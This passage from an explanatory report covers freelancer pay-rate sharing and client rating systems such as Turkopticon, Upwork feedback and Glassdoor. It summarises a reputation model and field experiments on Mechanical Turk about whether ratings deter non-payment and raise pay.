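Clients who could not see past rates looked at about 7 per cent more applications and asked more applicants questions. They hired someone for 43 per cent of jobs, compared with 40 per cent for clients who could see past rates. The freelancers they hired had earned 13 per cent less on average in the past and agreed to $10.93 an hour, compared with $12.29 in the other group. Public pay records therefore seem to help freelancers who have already earned high rates and hold back those who haven't.

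Hiding past rates may also have helped freelancers when they haggled. When the agreed rate differed from the freelancer's bid, the freelancer got 96 per cent of the bid if the client could not see past rates, and 88 per cent if the client could. This comparison covers only 105 hires in each group, so it is much less certain than the finding on who got hired. Applicants also did not know that their past rates were hidden, and some with low past rates might have bid more if they had.

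In another experiment, described in Horton, Johari and Kircher (2024), *Sorting through Cheap Talk*, a platform asked clients how much they were willing to pay for experience and showed the answers to freelancers for a random selection of jobs. Freelancers asked for more from clients who wanted experts and for less from those who wanted beginners. Jobs for beginners also drew far fewer applications. The platform made as many matches as before, but total spending rose by about 3 per cent because clients bought more hours from freelancers who suited them better.

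Freelancers had learned something about A, the formula's term for the most each client would pay. Those who applied to generous clients used this to raise their prices, while those who applied to thrifty clients used it to lower theirs and avoid asking too much.

The platform decided what to reveal in both experiments, and on TaskRabbit the client did. None of these studies isolates the effect of pay data that freelancers gather and share themselves.

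### Setting a floor instead

A minimum rate works differently from shared information. It stops freelancers from undercutting one another below a certain price, whether or not they know what others charge, but still lets the client pay people different amounts. If the client with two jobs worth 100 each faced a floor of 60, they could pay one freelancer 60 and the other 75 and still keep 65. The cheaper freelancer would gain 20, and both would still be hired.

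That example assumes the two freelancers are equally good. Horton (2025), in *Price Floors and Employer Preferences*, tested a pay floor on a marketplace where freelancers varied in quality. The experiment randomly assigned minimums of $0, $2, $3 or $4 an hour to about 160,000 job posts, according to *RCTs and the minimum wage* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Freelancers could not bid below a job's minimum.

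Clients who faced a higher minimum hourly rate hired somewhat less often and paid more per hour when they did hire. They also bought far fewer hours. Horton argues that hours fell partly because clients switched to more productive freelancers, who finished sooner.

In a hypothetical case, one freelancer charges $2 an hour and needs ten hours for a job, which costs the client $20. Another charges $4 an hour and needs six hours, which costs $24. Without a minimum rate, a client who cares only about cost hires the slower freelancer. With a $4 minimum, the slower freelancer would cost $40, so the client hires the faster one. Hourly pay for the job doubles, and hours fall from ten to six. The client spends $4 more, and the slower freelancer earns nothing from the job.

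After the experiment, the platform imposed a minimum rate on the whole market. Clients still moved towards more productive freelancers, and they posted far fewer of the jobs that the minimum affected. The permanent minimum was harsher for less productive freelancers in one respect, because during the experiment someone priced out of one job could bid on another that had no minimum.

These results come from a marketplace for projects such as programming and data entry. A pay floor might have eliminated fewer jobs on Mechanical Turk, where Dube and colleagues' estimates suggest that many clients could have paid much more and still made a profit. But some workers there did not want one.

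Mankar, Shah and Lease (2017), in *Design Activism for Minimum Wage Crowd Work*, posted a decoy task on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers who accepted it were told they could not do it because it would pay less than the minimum wage where they lived. The researchers then asked them whether this was a good policy and paid them the promised reward for answering. Of the Indian workers who took a side, 31 were in favour and 15 against. Among Americans, 55 were in favour and 121 against.

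The Indian and American workers were judging very different minimums. The researchers put the Indian minimum at $0.28 an hour, which would have ruled out few tasks. The American minimum was $7.25, while typical pay on the site was about $2 an hour, according to logs from the same period. A strict minimum at that level would have taken away most of the American workers' tasks unless clients raised their rewards. Among all the workers who objected, the most common reason was that they could decide for themselves what to accept. The researchers had just turned these workers away from a task, which may also have encouraged objections. In a separate survey that asked the question without the decoy, 32 workers were in favour and 33 against.

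Of the 88 people who responded as clients, 51 said they would prefer to pay the local minimum, but only 10 of those 51 would block people from tasks that paid less. Mankar and colleagues could not check that the respondents were clients, and some may have been workers. Even if they were all clients, their answers suggest that a voluntary minimum would change little.

### Which freelancers gain from shared rates

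How published rates affect pay depends largely on whether the data identify the client. One freelancer's rise barely moves a median drawn from hundreds of projects for different clients, so no client has reason to refuse it for fear of setting an example. If the data list what a particular client pays, every rise becomes the starting point for the next negotiation. Anonymous averages are therefore safer to negotiate with, though freelancers learn less from them about what any one client can afford.

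Data on what each client pays are more useful where workers can't negotiate. Workers on Mechanical Turk could only accept or refuse the reward offered, so sharing rates gave clients little extra reason to resist raising it. Sharing could still have helped workers find clients who paid more. If that had raised the elasticity of labour supply from 0.1 to 0.5, the most profitable reward for clients would have risen from about 9 to 33 per cent of what the task was worth to them. But workers were already sharing hourly rates through browser add-ons when Dube and colleagues measured an elasticity near 0.1. Either too few people used these tools or there were too few better-paid tasks to move to.

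Freelancers who charge less than clients would pay them are the most likely to gain from learning others' rates. A designer with 200 good reviews who charges $15 when similar designers get $25 can probably ask for more, because switching to another applicant would leave the client worse off. A newcomer with no reviews may need a low price to get hired at all, and raising it to the median could remove the only reason to choose them.

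Some freelancers could lose pay because clients can read a public spreadsheet of rates too. A client who has been paying $40 an hour may question that rate on seeing that the median is $25. Freelancers with good reasons for charging more, such as rare skills or faster work, need data detailed enough to show those reasons, but organisers tend to withhold that detail to protect contributors.

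## How freelancers rate clients, and why it should work in theory

Knowing the going rate does not protect a freelancer from a client who agrees to it and then refuses to pay. To avoid such clients, freelancers need to know how each one has treated other freelancers. Amazon offered no way to rate clients on Mechanical Turk, so workers built their own record of how clients behaved.

### Four scores beside each task

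In 2008 Lilly Irani posted a task on Mechanical Turk that asked workers what they would put in a "Workers' Bill of Rights". Irani reports that 35 of the 67 people who answered felt that clients regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, and 26 wanted faster payment. Only seven mentioned a minimum wage or a minimum payment per task. Several wanted a union, while several others said explicitly that they did not.

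Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon around the complaints that many workers shared. Workers scored each client from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- communicativity, or how well the client responded to questions and concerns
- generosity, or how well the tasks paid for the time they took
- fairness in approving or rejecting work
- promptness in approving work and paying for it

The site never merged the four scores into one number, so a worker who needed money by Friday could check promptness while others ignored it. Reviewers also had to write a comment, which helped readers judge whether to believe the scores.

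*Operating an Employer Reputation System* (Silberman and Irani, 2016) dates the prototype to October 2008 and the launch to January 2009. The site needed reviews to be useful, so Dolores Labs, a company that bought large amounts of work on Mechanical Turk, paid workers to write the first 300. One of the company's founders thought it was among the better clients and expected reviews to reward firms like it. Under its later name, CrowdFlower, the company received more low ratings than any other client on the site.

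By January 2016, about 56,000 people had opened Turkopticon accounts and about 35,000 were using the browser add-on. Users had posted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 clients, or about seven per client. A small minority wrote most of the reviews. In a typical month, about 1,000 people posted reviews, most of them only one, while a dozen or so posted more than 50.

### From one worker's review to another's decision

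As a worker browsed the task list, the add-on found each client's Amazon ID in the page and put a small button beside the client's name. Hovering over the button showed the client's four average scores and a link to the written reviews.

Suppose a client offers 5 cents for each of 5,000 receipts that workers type up. One worker finds that the images load badly and posts a short warning, leaving the scores blank. After typing 40 receipts, the worker edits the review to give the client a 2 for generosity. The worker can't rate fairness or promptness yet, because the client has up to 30 days to approve or reject the work. Three weeks later the client rejects all 40, and the worker adds a 1 for fairness and a sentence about what happened.

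If six earlier reviewers gave the client an average of 4.5 for fairness, a new rating of 1 lowers the average to 4.0. Another worker who sees only that number may think the client is fine, but the comments show that the client rejected a whole batch. After reading them, the worker can skip the task or try two or three receipts before doing more. Reading comments takes time, but Silberman and Irani note that people who left bad reviews often regretted not reading the existing ones first.

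Turkopticon ran without moderators for its first two years. Irani and Silberman then invited its most prolific reviewers to moderate, posted on a worker forum the names of those who agreed, and waited a week for objections, but received none. Any user could flag a review, and the site hid it once a moderator added a second flag.

### Ratings run by a platform and by a membership group

On Upwork, freelancers and clients rate each other through the platform. When a contract ends, the freelancer has 14 days to rate the client, and neither side sees the other's rating until both have submitted one or the 14 days have passed, according to Upwork's *Give Feedback*. Freelancers used to score clients in several categories, but since 31 March 2026 they have given a single rating out of five stars. This is quicker but gives other freelancers less information. For example, three stars could now mean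 that a client pays late or that they never answer messages.

Every job post also has a box about the client. It includes the hire rate, which Upwork's *What is the "hire rate" I see on a client's profile?* defines as the share of the client's posted jobs that ended in a hire. In a forum thread with Robin S (2019), another Upwork user listed more details freelancers could see, including how long the client had been on the site, how much they had spent, their average hourly pay and what past freelancers had written about them.

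Freelancers on Upwork see all this without installing anything, while Turkopticon's scores reached only people who had heard of the add-on. But someone who does an unpaid test for an Upwork client and is never hired cannot rate that client, because freelancers leave ratings when a contract ends. On Turkopticon, a worker could post a warning before finishing a task.

Freelancers who find clients outside platforms have no shared job list to attach ratings to. The Freelancers Union, a US membership organisation, set up a separate website for them. Its *New tool lets freelancers rate clients and companies* (2011) announced Client Scorecard, where members could say, anonymously if they wished, whether a company paid on time, resisted giving a contract or paid the market rate. The first companies reviewed included Condé Nast and J.P. Morgan.

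Seven months later the site had a little over 400 reviews, more of them positive than negative, according to Freelancers Union's *Clean Slate with Clients for the New Year* (2012). One developer reported never receiving $10,000 for completed work. Freelancers Union had also heard that bad reviews might have pushed some companies to settle with freelancers, but called this evidence anecdotal. The reviews covered very few of the companies that hire freelancers, and members had to remember to look a company up before accepting work.

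### Why a client would choose to pay

A client who can keep work without paying for it saves money in the short term by doing so. Ratings discourage this only if enough workers see them, and Benson and colleagues built a model to work out how many are enough.

In each period of the model, a worker looks for a job and meets a client who promises to pay w for a task worth y to the client. The value y corresponds to A in the bargaining formula, the most a client would pay. The worker accepts or refuses. If the worker accepts and does the task, the client decides whether to pay, and no court or platform will intervene.

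A share p of workers can see every client's past behaviour through the ratings. The others know a given client's record with probability v, perhaps because they have worked for that client before. So v is high for clients who post a lot of work and low for obscure ones. The share of workers who know a client's record by either route is

p + (1 − p)v = p + v − pv

Workers accept a job if they know that the client has always paid, and refuse it if they know that the client has cheated or know nothing about the client. An honest client therefore hires a share p + v − pv of the workers it meets and makes y − w on each. A client who cheats makes y once, and no worker accepts its jobs after that.

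The last symbol, d, is the value to the client today of a dollar of profit in the next period. If d is 0.95, next period's dollar is worth 95 cents now and the one after that about 90 cents. A steady dollar every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − d), or $20. Honest clients keep paying as long as

(p + v − pv)(y − w)/(1 − d) ≥ y

The left side is the value of a good name, and the right side is what the client gets by cheating once.

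Suppose an obscure client promises 80 cents for a task worth $1 to them, with d = 0.95 and v = 0.1. Without ratings, p is 0 and the left side is 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.40. That is less than 1, so the client does better by cheating. Benson and colleagues estimated that about 55 per cent of people looking for work on Mechanical Turk used Turkopticon. With p = 0.55, the share who know the client's record rises to 0.595 and the left side to 2.38, so the client does better by paying. The two sides are equal when p is about 0.17.

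The table shows the left side for two kinds of client on the same task. A client pays when the figure is 1 or more.

| Share of workers who see the ratings (p) | Obscure client (v = 0.1) | Well-known client (v = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 3.60 |
| 0.17 | 1.01 | 3.67 |
| 0.55 | 2.38 | 3.82 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

A well-known client has good reason to pay even without ratings, because most workers would learn from experience if it didn't. Ratings matter most to small, honest clients, who would otherwise struggle to show strangers that they can be trusted.

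The condition is slightly too strict, because a client deciding whether to pay already has the finished task. Cheating saves the client the 80 cents and loses only the profit from future workers. The client therefore pays when (p + v − pv)(y − w)d/(1 − d) is at least w, which lowers the threshold for p from about 17 to 12 per cent. Turkopticon's estimated reach was well above both thresholds.

Better information also raises the highest pay that a client can credibly promise. Rearranging the original condition gives

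w ≤ y[1 − (1 − d)/(p + v − pv)]

For the obscure client, the limit is 50 cents without ratings and about 92 cents when 55 per cent of workers see them. Above the limit, the profit on each task is too small to be worth protecting. With ratings, a worker offered 92 cents has reason to believe the offer, though nothing in the model makes the client offer that much.

In the model, workers use ratings to avoid clients who don't pay. Suppose six clients in ten pay, and a task takes 50 cents' worth of effort. A worker who accepts every job for 80 cents loses 2 cents per job on average, because 0.6 × 80 − 50 = −2. A worker who uses ratings to refuse the cheats makes 0.6 × (80 − 50) = 18 cents per client they come across, before counting search time. Without ratings, a worker recognises only one client in ten, and averages 1.8 cents per client by refusing the unknown ones as well as the cheats. In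 the bargaining formula, this difference is a rise in o.

### What the model takes for granted

Ratings deter cheating only if clients care about the future. If d is 0.7, perhaps because the client needs a single survey filled in and will probably never post again, the obscure client's figure at p = 0.55 drops from 2.38 to about 0.40 and cheating becomes profitable. Even if every worker saw the ratings, a client promising 80 cents for a $1 task would cheat whenever d was below 0.8.

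The model also assumes that workers refuse jobs from clients they cannot check. This is reasonable for someone who would lose 2 cents each time, but a worker who badly needs money may take the risk. The model also assumes that workers keep searching even when most searches lead nowhere, which requires searching to cost almost nothing. In the example, workers without client ratings give up if finding each client costs them more than 1.8 cents.

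Benson and colleagues describe an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that nobody has reason to depart from, and acknowledge that others are possible. If workers refuse all work because they expect every client to cheat, a good reputation is worthless, so honest clients have no reason to protect one. Ratings can support trust where people already expect some clients to pay, but the model does not explain how that expectation begins.

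The theory also assumes that clients need a steady supply of workers, which fits Mechanical Turk better than a marketplace like Freelancer.com. If a terrible rating scared off nine in ten of the 63 people who apply for a typical Freelancer.com coding job, about six would remain. The client would still fill the job, though probably with someone less able to turn down work. One Mechanical Turk client similarly told Silberman and Irani that a bad score on Turkopticon made it effectively impossible to attract good workers.

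In the model, ratings are complete, accurate and free, but in practice the people who give them may prefer to keep quiet, lie or soften their opinions.

### Telling rivals about good work

A worker who finds a well-paid batch of 500 tasks earns less from it if other workers take some of the tasks. Benson and colleagues point out that the worker would earn most by hoarding the tasks and misleading everyone else. Diners who recommend a restaurant rarely have this problem, since they can usually still get a table.

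Workers posted good reviews anyway. By November 2013, Turkopticon's scores averaged 3.80 out of 5, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.72, close to the maximum of 1.83 possible with that average. Reaching the maximum would require 70 per cent of scores to be 5 and the rest to be 1, so the real scores must have been mostly at or near the extremes, with more good ones than bad. Benson and colleagues cite studies of other review sites that attribute reviewing to the pleasure of giving and a sense of fairness. Workers who had taken on large batches still had reason to keep quiet until the work ran out, and it is impossible to tell from the scores how many did.

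The conflict is weaker for some kinds of work. A worker loses nothing by recommending a survey they have finished and can't take again. On a marketplace, a freelancer usually rates the client after the project ends, but may hope for more work from that client and prefer not to attract competitors.

### New names and invented reviews

A client with a bad record can try to escape it by changing names. Benson and colleagues cite a study of residential plumbers in which firms with many complaints were more likely to change their names. Turkopticon attached its reviews to the client's Amazon ID, so they stayed with a client who changed the displayed name. A client could still escape them by opening a new account, which can't have been very hard, since Benson and colleagues created 36 client accounts for their own experiment.

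How far this undermines ratings depends on how many workers accept jobs from clients they know nothing about. In the example with p = 0.55, suppose a further share u of workers take a chance on an unknown client. An honest client makes 20 cents on each of the 0.595 + u workers it attracts per period. A client who opens a new account each time and never pays attracts only u workers but keeps the whole dollar on each. Serial cheating becomes more profitable, and ratings alone cannot prevent it, once u passes about 0.15, meaning that about 15 per cent of workers are desperate or careless enough to take that chance.

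Upwork's client box helps because a new client cannot easily fake years on the site or thousands of dollars in past payments. If freelancers avoid every client without a history, honest new clients suffer too, and they may have to pay extra or start with small jobs to earn trust.

Clients could also add good reviews to a bad account. Turkopticon did not check that reviewers had worked for the client, or even that they were workers. The experiment with the 36 accounts showed how easy this was. Benson and colleagues gave 12 of the accounts between 8 and 12 bad reviews each and another 12 a similar number of good ones, all copied from real reviews of other clients. Since the average client had about seven reviews, seven invented scores of 5 could raise an average of 2 to 3.5.

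Turkopticon linked each review to everything else the reviewer had written, so readers could spot an account that praised only one client. Moderators also looked at email addresses and questioned reviewers. In 2014, developers of Dynamo, another site for Mechanical Turk workers, found a way to connect a user to a real worker's account. Turkopticon users wanted to adopt it, but by November 2015 Amazon had disabled it. Upwork avoids most of the problem of fake reviews by accepting ratings only from people who had a contract together. A client who wanted fake praise would need to set up sham contracts, and Upwork bans users from working together to boost each other's profiles.

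Workers abused the system too. Some threatened clients with bad reviews unless they paid for work that both sides knew was poor, and Silberman and Irani heard that this sometimes worked. In 2012 a worker accused a graduate student of getting workers' accounts suspended, apparently because the student had used Amazon's "block" feature, which new clients often used to stop people from taking a survey twice. Another worker later posted the student's contact details, and the student received threatening messages, dozens on some days, before Irani and Silberman removed the details. One of the founders admitted in a 2013 interview with the German trade union IG Metall that they could do a better job of stopping such abuse.

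### Retaliation

Workers on forums told Irani and Silberman that they feared clients would punish them for critical reviews. Turkopticon showed only part of each reviewer's email address and later let reviewers choose a screen name instead. When a batch had thousands of workers, this usually kept the client from identifying a critic.

A client who hired one designer knows who wrote the review. Upwork's 14-day blind period prevents the client from reading a bad rating and then giving one in return, but it does not help with complaints made during the contract. A freelancer who disputes a missing payment must do so openly, and the client can take this into account when rating the freelancer.

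In Freelancers Union's *Freelance Platforms* (2026), members report that one such dispute can lead to a bad review, ruin their Job Success Score (Upwork's summary of how well their past contracts went) and cut their income. Freelancers Union is an advocacy group that collected these reports without counting them, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Freelancers do have more at stake than clients, because they may depend on their score to get the next job, while a client with one bad review can still choose among applicants.

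Upwork prohibits users from threatening others with feedback, but it would be difficult to prove that a client gave two stars out of spite. According to Upwork's *How to view and share your feedback from clients*, the platform no longer asks clients for the private ratings that used to count towards the Job Success Score. This helps freelancers a little, because a client can no longer lower the score without leaving a public rating. But clients can now read any private note a freelancer leaves, so the note is no use for criticism the freelancer is afraid to make openly.

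### Scores that drift upwards

Ratings can become less useful even when nobody cheats or retaliates. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online labour platform on which clients and freelancers rated each other under the same kind of blind system. In 2007, 33 per cent of completed contracts earned the freelancer a perfect five stars. By 2016, 85 per cent did, and the average rating had risen from 3.74 to 4.85.

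Ratings might have risen because freelancers improved, so Filippas and colleagues looked for other signs of what clients thought. In 2014 the platform began asking clients for a private rating that no freelancer or other client would see. Over the following months, private ratings fell while public ratings of the same contracts rose. Of the clients who privately said they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28 per cent publicly gave four stars or more.

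The researchers also trained a model on early reviews to predict a star rating from the client's written comments. By the end of the period, the model predicted an average of about 4.25 stars from the comments, while clients were giving 4.86. This suggests that more than half of the long-term rise was inflation, meaning clients gave more stars for the same satisfaction. Clients who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. This estimate of inflation is probably too low, because comments may also have become kinder.

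Filippas and colleagues attribute the rise in ratings to the harm a bad rating does. Clients don't want to damage someone's livelihood or deal with an angry freelancer, so some round up. As low scores become rarer, each one looks worse to the next client, until a three-star rating that once meant "acceptable" becomes a warning. Low scores therefore do more damage, which makes clients even more reluctant to give them.

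After ten months, the platform began showing other clients each freelancer's average private rating, calculated over groups of contracts so that freelancers generally couldn't tell who had given which rating. Private ratings started to rise immediately, while the tone of written comments changed little. Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain the rise, since clients were still hard to identify. Clients' reluctance to hurt freelancers' prospects explains it better.

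These were clients' ratings of freelancers, and freelancers' ratings of clients may follow a different pattern. An Upwork freelancer who hopes to be hired again has an even stronger reason to be generous. A Mechanical Turk worker reviewing a company anonymously had little reason to be generous, and Turkopticon's scores in 2013 still included many at the bottom of the scale. The main weakness of those scores was disagreement over what counted as good pay, which later led the team to record hourly rates instead.

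Changing the words attached to each score may help. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg, 2018) reports a randomised trial on an online labour market that added a question to the feedback form and tested different sets of verbal answers. Answers weighted towards the positive end greatly reduced rating inflation and revealed more about freelancers' quality. When most of the options are positive, a rater can choose a middling one without sounding cruel. But the private ratings in the other study also looked honest until they began to affect people's careers, so ratings on a new scale could also become inflated once everyone learns which answers lose freelancers work.

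Facts are harder to inflate than opinions. In 2015 Turkopticon's users and operators drafted a form that replaced the promptness score with the number of days the client took to pay, and asked whether the client had approved the work instead of relying on a fairness score alone. Workers would still have had to enter this information themselves. Amazon already had complete records of how often each client rejected work, and at least one worker asked its staff to publish them. Amazon had not done so when Silberman and Irani wrote about it in 2016.

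## What experiments found about client ratings

Benson and colleagues' model predicts that clients with good ratings attract workers faster, that workers who consult ratings earn more, and that honest but little-known clients depend on ratings most. The researchers tested these predictions on Mechanical Turk by posing as clients with good and bad ratings, having an assistant work for real clients, and tracking activity on the site when Turkopticon broke down.

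### Thirty-six invented clients

The researchers opened 36 client accounts, of which 12 had good reviews on Turkopticon, 12 had bad reviews and 12 had none. For 72 hours in July, they posted the same task from one account at a time, switching accounts every hour. For 20 cents, workers looked at a picture of a grocery receipt and typed in the name, quantity and price of each alcoholic drink. Each type of client got equal time in every part of the day, because the number of people looking for work changes from hour to hour. There were always more tasks than workers to do them, so the number of finished receipts showed how many workers each type of client could attract.

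Compared with badly rated clients, well-rated clients got receipts typed up 84 per cent faster and unrated clients 36 per cent faster. These are the researchers' preferred estimates, which adjust for the day and hour and leave out the last 12 hours.

During those hours, on the third afternoon, a worker posted a list of the 24 reviewed clients on Reddit, pointed out how alike they were, and suggested that fake accounts had written the reviews. A little over an hour later, the researchers told workers that everyone would be paid. In a simpler estimate that uses all 72 hours, well-rated clients got work about twice as fast as badly rated ones, but their lead over unrated clients was small enough to be due to chance.

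The gap between well-rated and badly rated clients also varied with the time of day. Well-rated clients got almost three times as much work between 6 a.m. and noon, but only 10 per cent more between noon and 6 p.m. Each of these comparisons covers just 18 hours, and the afternoon figure includes the time around the Reddit post, so some of the difference is probably noise. The experiment is better evidence that ratings affected where people worked than of how large the effect was.

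Ratings changed the speed of the work but not its quality. For all three types of client, between 61 and 63 per cent of receipts had no errors. Workers who had opened a task were about equally likely to accept it whatever the client's rating, which suggests that most used the ratings to decide which tasks to open.

Only about 55 per cent of workers used Turkopticon, according to the researchers' survey of 100, so the ratings must have affected its users more than these averages suggest. But the invented bad clients had the lowest score from every reviewer on everything rated, which was true of only about 1 per cent of real clients with a similar number of reviews. An ordinary bad record would probably have put off fewer people.

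Benson and colleagues also estimate that, to attract workers as quickly as a well-rated client paying 20 cents, an unrated client would have to pay 37 cents and a badly rated one 59 cents. This assumes that 1 per cent more pay brings in 0.43 per cent more workers, even when pay triples. If it brought in only about 0.1 per cent more, as Dube, Jacobs and their co-authors found on the same site, the badly rated client would have to pay $1.87. The result depends so heavily on this assumption that neither figure is a reliable guide to actual pay. But workers who barely reacted to a rise from 3 cents to 5 did react to ratings. They could learn from a rating, but not from the advertised reward, how long a task would really take and whether the client would pay.

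### Working for real clients without seeing their ratings

The experiment with invented clients showed that workers trusted the ratings. To test whether that trust was justified, the researchers had one assistant use Turkopticon to pick tasks from real clients. Clients counted as well rated if they scored above 3 out of 5 on all four qualities, and as badly rated if they scored below 3 on all four and below 2 for pay. A second assistant did the tasks as carefully as possible without knowing the ratings, because a worker who expects a client to cheat may do worse work and have it rejected for that reason.

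| | Good ratings | No ratings | Bad ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks submitted | 223 | 164 | 211 |
| Share rejected | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Average wait for a decision | 1.7 days | 2.3 days | 3.7 days |
| Average advertised reward | 28 cents | 16 cents | 28 cents |
| Typical time per task | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Hourly pay, counting rejected work as zero | $2.83 | $1.96 | $1.99 |

Longer tasks accounted for about 80 per cent of the pay gap between well-rated and badly rated clients, and non-payment for the other 20 per cent. Both groups advertised the same average reward, but the badly rated clients' tasks took nearly twice as long. Unrated clients set quick tasks but paid poorly because their rewards were low. A careful worker could have noticed the low rewards without help, but only someone who had done the badly rated clients' tasks would know how long they took.

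The 20 per cent figure understates the harm from rejections, because each one also lowered the worker's approval rate. A worker whose clients rejected 7 per cent of tasks would fall below a 95 per cent approval threshold, while one who worked only for well-rated clients would stay at about 99 per cent.

Well-rated and badly rated clients differed more clearly in rejections and waiting times than in pay, where the gap was barely statistically significant. All the figures come from one assistant working through one account. They probably make the badly rated clients look slightly better than they were, because some of those clients' tasks were so broken that the assistant could not submit them.

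This study shows that the ratings were accurate, but not that they made any client pay more. Workers scored clients partly on how well they paid, so we would expect high scores and high pay to go together even if no client had ever looked at Turkopticon. Even the best-rated clients paid the assistant only $2.83 an hour, 39 per cent of the US federal minimum wage.

### When Turkopticon went down

Turkopticon's servers failed seven times in about a year, for an average of ten and a half hours each time. Its operators blamed technical problems such as software updates, not heavy traffic, so the timing probably had little to do with how much work was available. Benson and colleagues combined the outage dates with records from a program that checked the tasks on Mechanical Turk every few minutes, and compared how quickly workers took each client's tasks during an outage with how quickly they took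 them in the weeks before and after.

During Turkopticon's outages, clients with good ratings lost workers if they seldom posted work and gained them if they posted often. Turkopticon users seem to have gone back to clients they knew because they could no longer check unfamiliar ones. Clients with bad ratings saw little change. The total amount of work rose very slightly, perhaps because workers spent less time reading and writing reviews.

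Badly rated clients did not pick up extra work during the outage, which is hard to reconcile with the experiment on invented clients. In that experiment, workers did 36 per cent more work for unrated clients than for badly rated ones, so an outage that made every client look unrated should have helped those with bad ratings. Turkopticon users may have remembered which clients had bad ratings, or avoided all unfamiliar clients until the site came back. It is also possible that real bad ratings, which were milder than the invented ones, had never put off many people.

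The outages were too short to test whether ratings stop clients from cheating. A client has little reason to start rejecting good work during a half-day outage, since the reviews will soon be back. The program also recorded only the rewards that clients promised, so it could not show whether workers received less of that money during the outages.

### Choosing better clients and raising pay

Ratings can help the workers who use them without raising pay overall. Suppose clients offer 1,000 hours of work, half from good clients at $2.83 an hour and half from others at $2.00, and workers fill all of those hours. If nobody can tell the clients apart, workers earn about $2.42 an hour on average. If half the workers can see ratings, they take all the good work and earn $2.83, while the others earn $2.00. Clients spend $2,415 either way, so the workers with ratings gain about 41 cents an hour and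 the others lose the same amount.

If everyone can see the ratings, they all compete for the same 500 good hours. Some workers get them by being quicker, but average pay goes back to $2.42 unless workers leave the other tasks undone. Good work on Mechanical Turk did run out, because clients posted tasks in batches of a fixed size. The 40 per cent gain in the assistant's pay is therefore the most that one worker could expect from using ratings, and is weak evidence of what would happen if every worker used them.

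The same caution applies to *Becoming the Super Turker* (Savage, Chiang and colleagues, 2020), a study of how to use ratings well. Most workers on the site used tools such as Turkopticon and TurkerView but still earned less than the minimum wage, so the researchers surveyed experienced workers who earned more than that and kept 68 careful responses. Of these workers, 78 per cent thought Turkopticon's fairness score was very or extremely important, and 72 per cent thought so of its pay score. On TurkerView, hourly pay mattered most to them, closely followed by fairness. On average, Turkopticon users wanted a client to score at least 3.7 for fairness and 3.2 for pay, and TurkerView users looked for at least $8.29 an hour.

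The researchers turned these habits into simple rules and gave them to a group of new workers, who over two weeks earned more than new workers without guidance. Savage and colleagues conclude that workers need to know how to use ratings as well as have access to them. Such guidance is useful to a newcomer, but there was not enough well-paid work for everyone to follow the rules. In the logs that Hara and colleagues analysed, only about 4 per cent of workers averaged more than $7.25 an hour.

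For ratings to raise pay overall, clients have to change their behaviour. Good clients could offer more work because they can fill it faster, or bad clients could pay better or stop hiring. None of the three studies on Mechanical Turk measured either change. Benson and colleagues were puzzled that clients with bad records kept the same names when opening a new account took little more than filling in forms. One explanation is that these clients did not know or care about their ratings, because enough workers never looked at them. Amazon later made it harder to open a new account by asking clients for a tax number.

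Some low-paying clients were still on Mechanical Turk more than ten years after Turkopticon began. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021) covered clients who posted language-processing tasks there. Workers had judged the pay of 67 of these clients on TurkerView, rating 24 as paying "poorly" or "very badly" and 29 as paying "well" or "generously". The survey covers one period, so it cannot show whether any client improved after a bad review. Its hourly figures are no sign of progress either. Of the clients with such figures, 64 per cent averaged more than $10, but the average client in the logs from 2014 to 2017 already paid $11.58.

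A good rating could lower pay. Benson and colleagues consider a well-rated client who wants fewer mistakes and has two people type up each receipt, with a third to settle disagreements. The client could cut each person's reward by more than half to keep the total cost the same, and still get the work done faster than an unrated client. Accuracy would rise from 89 to about 97 per cent. Workers would probably soon give such a client lower ratings for pay, which limits how far clients can use this tactic.

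There is some evidence that people accept lower pay from an employer with a good reputation. In an experiment described in Glassdoor's *Why Online Reviews Matter for Employer Brand* (2024), people who read a positive review of a company were more eager to apply and said they would ask for smaller salary increases than people who read a neutral or negative one. Glassdoor publishes employee reviews, so it has an interest in persuading companies that reviews matter, and the job in the experiment was hypothetical. Well-rated clients on Mechanical Turk paid more, but workers there were rating pay itself. Freelancers might instead charge less to a client praised for being friendly and clear.

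### Reviews of ordinary employers

Most research on reviews by workers is about reviews of companies with employees, especially on Glassdoor. It includes the best evidence that employers respond to what reviewers write.

Ma, Sheng and Xie (2023), in *Employer Reputation and the Labor Market*, matched Glassdoor ratings with applications on Dice, a job site. Glassdoor rounds a company's rating before showing it. If it rounds to one decimal place, job seekers see true averages of 3.44 and 3.46 as 3.4 and 3.5, even though the two companies are almost equally well liked. Any sharp difference in applications between companies just either side of such a threshold is probably due to the displayed number.

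Companies whose ratings were rounded up attracted workers more easily, and they responded by posting more new jobs and reopening old ones. The effects were strongest for private, smaller and less established companies. This is consistent with the Turkopticon outages, in which little-known clients with good ratings lost the most. The additional postings also suggest that good employers may offer more work when ratings help them recruit, which would raise average pay if the new jobs are better than the ones people leave. But Xie withdrew the paper in September 2023, noting that access to the data needed updating, so its findings are provisional.

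Employers may also improve after bad reviews. *The Disciplinary Effect of Social Media* (Dube and Zhu, 2021) compared companies before and after their first Glassdoor reviews, using differences in when those reviews appeared. (Svenja Dube is not the Dube who studied pay on Mechanical Turk.) Companies scored higher on employee relations and diversity after the reviews. The study covered more than 2,700 companies, and only those with negative early reviews took steps to improve, according to Gabelli School's *Svenja Dube, PhD, Assistant Professor of Accounting and Taxation*. Improvement was also concentrated in companies that relied heavily on labour.

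These companies had more to lose from bad reviews than most clients of freelancers do, because they needed to recruit and keep staff for years, and some had investors who read the reviews. Neither applies to a shop owner who wants one website repaired. The study also measured corporate responsibility scores, which a company can raise without raising anyone's pay.

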